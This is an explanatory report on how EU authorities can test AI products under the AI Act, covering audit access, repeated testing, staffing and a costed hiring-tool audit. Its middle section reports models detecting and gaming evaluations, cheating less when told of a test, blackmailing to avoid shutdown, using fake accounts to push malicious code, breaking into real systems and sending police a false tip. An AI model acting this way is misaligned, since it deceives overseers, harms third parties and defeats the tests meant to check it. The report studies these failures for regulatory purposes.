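Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only the earlier question of whether a system is high-risk, and leave other obligations to later documents.

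### What auditors can learn with more access

Everything so far assumes a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers, which specialists call black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare it with two deeper kinds. White-box access lets an auditor see the model's internal calculations and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers development records, such as training data, source code and the company's own test results. (Grey-box access, to some of the internals, falls between black and white.)

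With access to a model's internals, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. They can also retrain the model slightly to see whether a harmful ability remains despite its refusals. Development records help them decide what to test. For example, if the people who labelled the training data all came from one country, an auditor would know to test the system with users from elsewhere.

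Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system "without additional assumptions". The rule of three is consistent with this, because it assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Theoretical work also shows that testing cannot find some hidden behaviours. Internal access doesn't currently provide a guarantee either because, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, methods for interpreting large models are still imperfect.

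Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider black-box access, which lets an auditor query the system, the minimum that every auditor should have. Its results certainly come from the system, whereas other kinds of evidence are less conclusive. It is also cheaper, protects trade secrets, and lets an auditor use the same test on products built in different ways. They agree that it isn't always enough, since queries can't show whether a developer followed good practice, but they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary.

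The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, and they point to a better use of the technical documentation in market surveillance. A tester can use the file to find the groups with the least training data, or the conditions the maker did not test, and then run a limited number of trials where failures are most likely.

Short deadlines also limit what a test can prove, because they leave evaluators little time to design new tests or repeat surprising results. Two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) rates access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them, and how long they have. With more access, auditors could leak trade secrets or details of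 a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can control most of this risk with methods from other industries, such as restricted accounts and supervised reading rooms.

Even a thorough audit goes out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each audit state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold, with automated checks between audits. The AI Act's certificates do not lapse automatically after an ordinary update.

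### Why AI may be easier to test than physical goods

Software is well suited to testing in several ways. Every copy of a program is identical, while factory goods vary, as PIP's implants and the pandemic respirators did. A laboratory that tests five lighting chains has to assume that the other 50,000 are similar. A fault in one copy of a program is in every copy, so one finding can justify action on all of them, and the maker can often send out the repair the same day.

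Software tests are also cheap to repeat. An authority would not pull apart 30,000 lighting chains, but it can run 30,000 inputs through a program without destroying anything. If each run cost one cent (an invented figure), the whole test would cost $300. The authority could run the same test on the next version and share it with authorities in other countries.

Testers may not need that many runs, because failures often cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small language models about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems, changing the names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers used an automatic method that finds such weak spots, tests them more heavily and then corrects the total for the extra testing. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs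 than random testing for an equally precise estimate. In another case, it needed between 4 and 16 times fewer.

The method works best where the possible inputs can be listed and a computer can check the answers, as with these maths problems. It also needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out the combinations of model and problem in which failures were too rare to study. When failures cluster, a small random test can easily miss them altogether.

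For some programs, a mathematical proof can replace part of the testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers all inputs except a region that accounts for one in 1,000, the tester only has to sample that region, and three million failure-free runs are enough. Such a proof covers the program exactly as written. It is not possible for a physical product such as a cable, which only approximates its drawing.

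Usage logs could solve much of the problem of unrepresentative tests. A company that records how people use its product can draw test inputs from those records instead of inventing them, and can check real outputs for failures. A random sample of 30,000 logged uses without a failure would support the 1-in-10,000 bound for actual customers during the period the logs cover. Makers of lighting chains have no similar records and mostly learn about faults from complaints and accidents.

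These advantages depend on someone being able to recognise a failure, and an employer can't tell from even complete logs which rejections were mistakes. Copies are identical only if they run with the same settings, data sources and tools, so two customers of the same vendor may in effect have different products.

The argument that AI systems are easier to test than physical products is therefore strongest for narrow systems with a fixed task, a known range of inputs, and answers that someone can check. For a program that reads one kind of scan, or an app that must mark its images, an authority could keep a private set of test cases and run it on every new version. It could never test every batch of plugs this way. A general chatbot in a teddy bear has none of these features. Automated testing would still find many of its faults cheaply, but a clean result would be much weaker evidence about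 what it might tell a child.

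## Experiments on AI behaviour inside and outside tests

A lighting chain behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a living room. A program that reads X-rays is similar. It normally gives the same image the same score every time, and has no information about who is asking or why. A new scanner can change the program's results, but the program won't do better for an inspector unless somebody designed it to, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

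General-purpose language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer and then a wrong one. They also process the whole text of a request, including any signs that it comes from a tester. Inconsistent answers and the ability to detect tests are therefore far bigger problems for chatbots in toys, and other products built on language models, than for narrow classifiers such as fracture detectors.

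### Easy questions, asked 16 times

Most published scores show how often a model is right on one try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how often 18 language models were right every time. They used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four versions, which share the same task but differ in details such as names, word order or the layout of the picture. Each model answered every question six times. From those answers the researchers calculated the chance that it would be right on four tries at each of the four versions, or 16 times out of 16.

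The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The table shows some of the 18 models, including one at two settings.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on 16 tries at four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest effort | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low effort | 94.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
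| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The single-try score is useful to a customer who wants to know how many answers in 100 will be right, but a safety authority has to decide whether a product does a particular thing reliably, because thousands of people will ask for it in their own words. Suppose the tasks were safety rules for a talking toy that performed as well as the five best models did here. An inspector who tried each rule once would find a fault in about 3 rules out of 100. An inspector who tried each rule 16 times, in four wordings, would find a fault in about 14.

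How the tester uses those 16 tries also matters. If the five best models had made their mistakes at random, they would have answered correctly on all 16 tries for only about 60% of the tasks. The actual figure was 86%, because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers in 324. Rewording a question revealed something new about the best model, while repeating it revealed almost nothing. Cheaper models also gave different answers to the same question, so testers need to both repeat and reword questions for them.

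The exam overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during the writing. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly on one try, which is worse than the leading models did on the exam as a whole. Nobody measured how people would do on 16 tries. The exam also doesn't measure danger, since mistakes such as miscounting mugs are harmless. An authority could use the method, but it would need its own questions, and 16 tries is still very few compared with the number of times customers will use a product.

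### What the 96% counts

Repeating a test doesn't show how a model behaves in real use if the model behaves differently in every test. Researchers have therefore begun to measure evaluation awareness, which is when a model identifies its situation as a test, correctly or not. In late 2026, two very different figures appeared for Claude Mythos 5.2, an advanced model from Anthropic.

The higher figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The model did not necessarily conclude that it was. The figure covers only one test, so it isn't a rate for tests in general.

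*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in an automated audit. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 meant weak evidence of awareness, or awareness that wasn't connected to anything the model did. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, meaning that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. That share was up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

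The 96% refers to runs in which the thought came up, and the 43% to transcripts in which the judge thought it influenced a choice. The second figure is closer to what an authority needs, but the choice could be trivial. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

How often a model suspects it is being tested doesn't show how well its test result predicts its behaviour in real use. In an invented example, the less suspicious of two models has the more misleading result. The first model suspects a test in 96% of runs and takes a forbidden shortcut 3% of the time, whether or not it suspects a test, so its test result is accurate. The second suspects a test in half of the runs and never takes the shortcut in those, but takes it in 20% of the others. Testers would report a rate of 10% for the second model,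 but customers would see 20% if it never suspected a test in real use.

A developer can also decide that a test is useless because the model often identifies it as a test. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The tests used fictional situations that tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model often said it was being tested, and that "we do not trust it to be representative" of real extreme situations. The tests were many variants of just three scenarios, which probably made them easier to recognise. Withholding the results was more honest than publishing reassuring ones, but it left outsiders with no results from these tests.

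### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

To measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, a researcher has to give it the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. Sorting existing runs by whether the model mentioned testing is not enough, because the runs that look most artificial may also be the ones with the strongest incentive to misbehave, so the two groups would differ in more than suspicion.

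peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did a small experiment of the right kind. Two Claude models worked on a task that offered an easy way to cheat. In half of the comparison, the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
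| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence announcing the test hardly affected the older model's cheating, but it cut cheating by the newer model, Fable 5.2, by about four-fifths. An inspector who announced the test would therefore have missed most of the cheating that Fable 5.2 did without an announcement.

The author calls the result very tentative. The experiment took a couple of days and tested one sentence, chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments. The sentence may also have worked as an instruction, since a model told that its behaviour is being measured could infer that cheating is unwelcome. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test even without the sentence, in which case 34% is too low an estimate of what it would do unobserved.

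Other results from peralice suggest how such a model could mislead a buyer. On tasks designed as traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, which made Fable 5.2 look far more honest. But Fable 5.2 did exploit a flaw in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice thinks it lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, much of the threefold difference reflects how recognisable the traps were.

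OpenAI has reported a similar trend in its own models. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes the finding and concludes that inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

### When a model wrongly believes it is in a test

Models don't always behave better when they believe they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer, who had nothing to do with the evaluation, to approve malicious code.

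AISI then recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results.

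Anthropic reached a compatible finding after four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The exercise materials described the setting to the models as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

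These cases give an authority a reason to treat good and bad test results differently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, since Mythos 5's reasoning contained the same justification when the people were real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model may have recognised the test. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation. Scores would improve in either case, so a better score can't settle the disagreement.

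### Training that raises only the test score

A test can also lose its value even if the model does not recognise it as a test. Earlier research found that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct this fault.

Training the model on similar dilemmas with good responses improved its test score but not its results in separate audits for misbehaviour in other situations. According to a summary by ice-ice-bear (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on invented scenarios of this kind and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but still misbehaved in unfamiliar scenarios.

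Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on examples of good responses alone cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasoning behind the same responses cut it to 3%.

The researchers also trained a model on examples of it advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma, which looked nothing like the test. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice improved the test score as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model trained on advice did better in the separate audit. Training can therefore produce good behaviour that carries over to new situations. Claude Opus 4.5 and later models no longer misbehave in the unfamiliar scenarios, according to ice-ice-bear.

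Two sets of training data produced the same gain on the test but different behaviour elsewhere, which is the important result for market surveillance. If two makers reported those scores in their technical documentation, their products would look equally good to an inspector. The difference would appear only in a test that the makers hadn't trained for, or possibly in the training data description that the AI Act requires.

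As with the diesel cars that engineers had designed around the official test, the measurements in the file are genuine but provide too little information about ordinary use.

Volkswagen intended to deceive regulators, but an AI developer can unintentionally create a similar gap between a product's behaviour inside and outside tests by fixing faults and testing again, as any responsible maker would. In that case there is no hidden program for an investigator to find, and the developer may be as surprised as the authority. Penalties for deception do little to prevent an unintended gap. Keeping some test questions private would help more, as would asking makers which tests they trained for.

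Narrow classifiers also have this problem. For example, a mammography program missed many cancers on one make of scanner. External validation works because the maker hasn't adjusted the product to the outsider's data, which is also why separate audits worked at Anthropic.

### What Claude did on real websites

Observations outside planned tests are rarer and usually come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes what Claude models did on real websites. In some cases they exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, or reached data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

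Claude Haiku 4.5, the model whose blackmail results Anthropic had withheld, sent false information to the police while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the form for tips and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

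The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The delay is more worrying than the damage. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 or 8 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had complete records of what its model had done, but someone had to search them for the right thing to find the tip.

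Anthropic's search for break-ins during security exercises had the same weakness. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It didn't find a fourth, from January, until August, because the first scan had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This shows that a company can search its logs thoroughly, but Anthropic began to do so only after it knew that something had gone wrong.

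Neither account gives a failure rate for ordinary customers. The incidents happened during evaluations and Anthropic's own work, and Anthropic doesn't say how many comparable tasks ended without trouble. The incidents do show that models took actions on live websites that their developer hadn't intended, and that the developer's routine checks missed some of them for months. The blackmail tests could hardly have predicted the false tip. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, and the form was an ordinary one that the instructions failed to cover.

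The company has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. It has also built tools that, in its own trials, blocked all the cases it described. The company already knew about those cases, so a more demanding trial would use incidents the tools' developers had never seen.

### Products built on these models

A company that builds a recruitment tool or a talking toy on one of these models may put the model developer's test results in its own file. The evidence on consistency is the clearest reason to be sceptical of relying on them. A score applies to one model at one setting, and a maker that chooses a low effort setting to save money gets a less dependable product under the same model name. Many everyday products probably also run on cheaper models, where the gap between one try and 16 is much wider. An authority can check this without access to the model's internals by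 asking several versions of each question repeatedly.

How much evaluation awareness matters depends on the product. The experiments mostly involved models working as agents, with tools and an obvious incentive to misbehave. A tool that ranks CVs has less opportunity to misbehave, and a tester can feed it real applications through an ordinary customer account, so the test looks like normal work. A realistic test is much harder to build for an agent that books travel or changes records on other companies' websites, and a safe test may look artificial because the tester has cut the agent off from the real websites.

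None of these studies compared a finished product's safety test results with the same product's behaviour with ordinary customers. The direct way to make this comparison is to score a random sample of logged conversations by the same rules as the test. Until someone does this for a given product, a failure in a realistic test is good grounds for requiring a correction, but a pass mainly shows that the product can behave well.

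## What authorities can realistically test: powers, staff and methods

To compare a hiring tool's test results with how the tool treats real applicants, an authority needs both a legal right to the evidence and staff who can analyse it. The AI Act provides most of the legal rights, but it is much harder to establish how many authorities have the staff.

### From the file to the source code

The AI Act adopts the powers in Regulation 2019/1020, the general market surveillance law, and adds some for software. Most of the additions are in *Article 74*, which the European Commission has published online as amended in July 2026. The table lists the powers from least to most intrusive.

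| Power | What the authority gets | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The maker's full documentation | It must be relevant and necessary for the authority's task |
| Data | The training, validation and test data used to develop a high-risk system | The same |
| Remote access | The documents and data through a software interface, without a visit | Where appropriate, with security safeguards |
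| Testing | Samples, which the authority may buy under a cover identity, inspect and reverse-engineer, including remotely | Where appropriate |
| Source code | The code of a high-risk system | A reasoned request, and two further conditions |

The authority must also need the code to assess conformity, and must either have exhausted testing and checks based on the maker's data and documents or have shown that these are insufficient.

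Source code is the only material that an authority must wait to examine. Nothing in the article prevents an authority from testing a system before reading the file, and for software sold online, buying a sample can be as simple as opening a customer account. Authorities that read the file first and test later, or never, do so out of habit or to save money.

The data power covers only the data used to develop the system, and the maker may not have all of it. A company that built its CV sorter on another firm's language model can hand over its own examples but probably not the text that the other firm used. The data also describe past applicants, not the people now applying to a particular employer. The authority has to get current applicants' records from the employer, which it can do because the act extends the general powers to companies that use AI systems as well as those that make them.

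Source code can reveal little about an AI system's behaviour. In a system that learned from examples, most of the behaviour comes from numerical parameters, and the code may do little more than load them. Article 74 mentions only source code, so a maker could dispute whether it has to hand over the parameters. Code would be useful if somebody had written an explicit rule into it, such as one that detects a test account, as Volkswagen's software detected the official emissions test.

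### Systems that comply and are still dangerous

Under Article 82 of the AI Act, an authority can act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. It must first evaluate the system and consult the national body that protects fundamental rights. If it finds such a risk, it must require the company to remove it without undue delay, and may set a deadline, according to RGPD's *Article 82*. The Low Voltage Directive contains a similar rule for lighting chains.

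When lawmakers wrote Article 82, they evidently expected some compliant systems to be unsafe. The article also takes away a maker's easiest defence, which is to show complete papers and a passed standard. But an authority needs evidence from outside the file to use it, such as its own test, a complaint or an accident, so an authority that only reads files will hardly ever have grounds to do so.

The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 82*, but authorities have little to use it on until the postponed high-risk requirements take effect.

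### Are there really 2,000 AI authorities?

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, takes its figure from the lists of authorities that member states have notified. These lists include existing product regulators in 38 categories, from medical devices to fertilisers.

An EU total of 2,000 market surveillance authorities is hard to reconcile with a count made for the European Parliament. In *Mapping the funding gaps in the market surveillance and customs enforcement*, Casolari, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) found 178 authorities across France, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, or about 36 per country. The other 22 countries would need an average of 83 each to bring the total to 2,000. Germany may well have that many, because its states do much of the work, but Malta and Luxembourg surely don't.

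A more likely explanation is that some agencies appear in the lists several times. An agency responsible for toys, heaters and lighting chains would count three times. Two entries for each of the 38 categories in each of the 27 countries would make 2,052.

Some of the 38 categories also have nothing to do with the AI Act, such as crystal glass labelling, which is covered by a law that Annex I doesn't include. The 2,000 is therefore best read as a rough count of entries in product-safety lists. It gives almost no indication of how many bodies could examine an AI system. CMS gives the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira as examples of its 2,000.

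The number that have taken on the AI work is far smaller. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* named a national contact point for eight of the 27 countries:

| Country | Contact point | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Communications commissioner | Final |
| Ireland | Enterprise minister | Final |
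| Italy | Cybersecurity agency | Final |
| Latvia | Consumer protection centre | Final |
| Lithuania | Communications regulator | Final |
| Luxembourg | Data protection commission | Pending |
| Slovenia | Communications agency | Pending |
| Spain | AI supervision agency | Pending |

That is the latest full list, and it undercounts, because a country only has to name a contact point if it has several authorities, and some may have designated authorities without appearing in the list. But some of the gaps are real. When the AI transparency rules began to apply in August 2026, Denmark had still not settled who would supervise them, because its bill had lapsed with the March election (B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026)). The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deep fake had no real way to complain.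 The main industry federation also objected, because companies can't wait for parliament before they comply and need somebody to ask for guidance.

The authorities on the list will also differ in expertise. The Lithuanian regulator already runs a radio laboratory, but that doesn't help it test software that sorts CVs. Which authority is responsible also depends on the product. A financial supervisor normally oversees a bank's credit-scoring system, and a medical device regulator normally oversees a program that reads scans.

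### How much they check now

Figures for ordinary products give some idea of how many checks authorities can carry out. According to Ashton's *European product act* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, authorities checked 102 products per million EU inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. That is roughly 46,000 products for a population of about 450 million. At the same rate, a country of five million would check about 510 products a year, across everything from toys to machinery. The European Commission calls this level of market surveillance "insufficient".

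In the same year, 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the EU, about 100,000 for each of the 46,000 products checked. Many of those checks were on goods in shops. The number of laboratory tests was presumably well below 46,000, because a check can consist of reading a label. The individual programmes that report tests are small. The British sampling programme, for example, tested 583 products in a year.

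Customs officers, who see imports first, checked 203 items per million in 2022, 124 in 2023 and 82 in 2024. Casolari and colleagues report that the number of controls rose, but the number of parcels rose much faster. *EU customs controls fail to keep pace with e-commerce surge, report shows* (Pandiello, 2026) describes wide national differences. EU Reporter (2026) notes that some new money has gone to customs laboratories, but these analyse goods, not software.

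EU law obliges member states to give their authorities sufficient money, equipment and staff. Casolari and colleagues found no aggregated public data on funding, so they wrote to the 178 authorities, but only a small minority replied. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what these authorities spend on a test or how many AI specialists they could afford. The researchers describe budgets that follow past practice and leave little flexibility for new risks, but they didn't estimate the shortfall.

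Some authorities are starting from nothing with AI outside existing product law. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, writes in *Market surveillance* that no surveillance structures existed for the sensitive uses in Annex III, which include hiring. It describes the future work as checking samples of AI products, reading documents such as declarations of conformity, and following up complaints. It does the same three things for lamps, and how well this work tests actual safety will depend largely on how much time goes to checking samples.

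### Union testing support and the AI Office

Small authorities may eventually be able to send AI systems elsewhere for testing. The European Commission's *Article 84* requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These will perform the same tasks for AI that EU testing facilities perform for other products, including testing at an authority's request and developing new methods, and will also give technical advice. The European Commission's *Recital 152* says their purpose is to reinforce member states' capacities.

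The article sets no deadline. The general law that created EU testing facilities dates from 2019, and the Commission designated the facility for radio interference in March 2025, nearly six years later. A similar delay for AI would leave national authorities without this support well after the high-risk rules begin to apply.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has an evaluation unit of 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Since August 2026 the office can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. This is a different job from checking hiring tools or medical devices, so the 36 don't count towards the staff available for that. The main overlap is where one company makes both the model and the product built on it, because the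 AI Office then supervises the product too. A recruitment firm that builds on another company's model is still supervised by its national authority.

### One hiring tool and two specialists

An invented case shows what a small authority could do with these powers. In 2028, it receives complaints about a program that scores CVs from 0 to 100. Employers invite applicants who score 70 or more. The authority has two specialists, who each work 200 days a year at a cost of €500 a day, and €150,000 a year for everything other than pay. All the figures are assumptions.

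Both specialists spend a day reading the technical documentation. The signed test report covers version 3.1, but the vendor is selling version 3.4. The accuracy figures compare men with women but not people with and without career breaks. The file may breach the documentation rules, and the specialists now know where to look for problems. They still don't know whether any of the figures are correct or whether version 3.4 puts anyone at an unfair disadvantage.

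The specialists spend a week running scripted queries through a customer account opened under another name. They write 400 CVs and make a second version of each that includes a two-year career break but has the same total experience, so that extra years of work can't explain a difference in scores. They submit each version three times and use the average score, in case the tool gives varying answers. The 2,400 submissions cost €1,200 at an assumed 50 cents each, on top of €3,000 for the subscription and €5,000 for staff time.

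Suppose the tool would invite 200 of the 400 applicants without the break and 164 with it. The break changes the outcome for 56 applicants, of whom 46 lose an invitation and 10 gain one. If the break didn't matter, gains and losses should be about equally common, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

That is strong evidence that the tool marks people down for career breaks, and the authority obtained it without asking the maker for anything. To prove unlawful discrimination, the authority would still have to show that the breaks affect one group more than another, probably women, and hear the maker's justification. The test used 400 invented CVs, so it doesn't show how many real applicants lost an interview. If it had found no difference, it would have cleared the tool only of marking people down for career breaks, not of faults that the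 specialists hadn't thought of or that occur too rarely for a test of this size to detect.

With months to examine the data, the specialists request the maker's data sets and an employer's records. They rerun the maker's test to see whether they get the accuracy stated in the file. They also check whether the same applicants appear in both the training and the test data, which would make the tool look better than it is. If past recruiters mostly rejected people with career breaks, the training data will show where the tool learned to do the same. The employer's records show how many real applicants with breaks scored just below 70, but not which of them would have done the job well.

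This stage is assumed to take 120 staff days and €20,000 for secure computing and an outside statistician. Much of the staff time would go on agreeing terms of access, protecting applicants' personal data and finding out what the columns in the data mean.

| Work on each tool | Staff days | Assumed cost | Tools per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| File only | 2 | €1,000 | 200 |
| File and queries | 12 | €10,200 | 33 |
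| File, queries and data | 132 | €90,200 | 3 |

The two specialists could therefore read 200 files in a year, read 33 and test the tools they describe, or investigate three tools thoroughly. A mixture is probably better. In the same 400 days, they could read 60 files, query 16 of those tools and investigate one as far as its data. Some of the 16 should be picked at random from tools whose files look clean, because otherwise the authority won't learn about the problems that reading files misses.

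Even if queries took two weeks instead of one, the authority could still test 18 tools a year. The plan is much less realistic for products such as talking toys, which have no simple output to compare, so somebody has to judge each answer.

### Which measures would catch which failures

Researchers, officials and companies have proposed many ways to narrow the gap between AI products' documented compliance and their actual safety. These proposals address different failures, so a good argument for one often doesn't support another.

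| Measure | Failure it would catch | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous purchase and testing | A product that differs from the sample or version in the file, or behaves better in an announced test | Faults that the test doesn't cover |
| Shared laboratories | Faults that a small authority lacks the skills or equipment to find | Faults caused by one customer's settings |
| Random repeat audits | False or careless results from a certifier | Faults that the original audit wasn't looking for |
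| Incident reports | Harm that no tester foresaw | Harm that nobody notices or reports |
| Access to logs | A difference between test results and ordinary use | Wrong decisions that look normal in the records |
| Product passports | Missing, outdated or mismatched documents | A bad product with good documents |
| Software that reads files | Gaps and contradictions in long files | False statements that fit together |

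Anonymous testing has the broadest evidence behind it. In the radio-interference campaigns, more than half of the failing products had declarations with no visible faults. ECOS's *Market surveillance and compliance of products* (2026), an environmental group's response to the Commission, lists missing documents and differences between declared and measured values as separate kinds of non-compliance, and an authority has to take measurements to find the second kind. The case for keeping the purchase secret is newer and has less evidence, mainly the small experiment in which an AI model cheated less when told about the test.

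The Gujarat field experiment tested random repeat audits as part of a reform that sharply cut false reports. No one has tried the same with notified bodies or AI developers. The method suits AI fairly well, though, because an authority could rerun a developer's reported test on the same data and compare the results.

Support for shared laboratories comes more from practical experience than from measured results. The radio authorities already avoid testing the same model twice, and the savings could be larger with AI. One country could write the CV test above, and 26 others could translate, adapt and run it for little more than the cost of the submissions. The AI Act allows authorities to propose joint investigations with one another and with the Commission, and the AI Office must help coordinate them.

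Incident reports eventually exposed the problem with the breast implants, but surgeons had reported only a small fraction of the ruptures. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which can include breaches of fundamental rights. An authority that receives such a report has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to *CHAPTER IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of that part of the act. Incident reporting may work for a surgical navigation system but seldom for a hiring system, because few of the people harmed would know it.

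Logs can fill part of that gap, and the AI Act already lets an authority request the automatic logs that a maker controls. But logs are useful only if someone searches them well, as Anthropic's slow discovery of the false police tip shows. An authority with two specialists would need to know what it was looking for, or request a random sample and read that.

### Better paperwork

The last two measures in the table would improve the documents or the reading of them, and neither would test anything.

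A digital product passport is an electronic record that identifies a product and links to its compliance information. The first become compulsory on 18 February 2027 for certain batteries, including those in electric vehicles. Under the new toy regulation, the passport will replace the declaration of conformity, and Ashton reports that the European Parliament would like other product laws to follow. An inspector could then see at once whether a document exists and belongs to the right model, which the radio authorities had found difficult to check.

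Product passports might also make missing paperwork less useful as a warning sign. If sellers can't list a product without filling in its passport, careless sellers will fill it in without changing the product, and authorities will no longer be able to identify them this way. This hasn't happened yet and may not, but there is no evidence so far that passports make products safer.

*The Article 10 verification gap*, by Henry, a software vendor, proposes a technical version of the same idea. It would use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole data set that changes if anyone alters a record. The fingerprint would show that the data an inspector receives are the data the maker registered. This would be useful, but it can't establish that the data represent real applicants or that the labels are right. Authorities can demand the data sets and examine them, so Henry's claim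 that they have no independent means to verify anything in a maker's description of its data is too strong.

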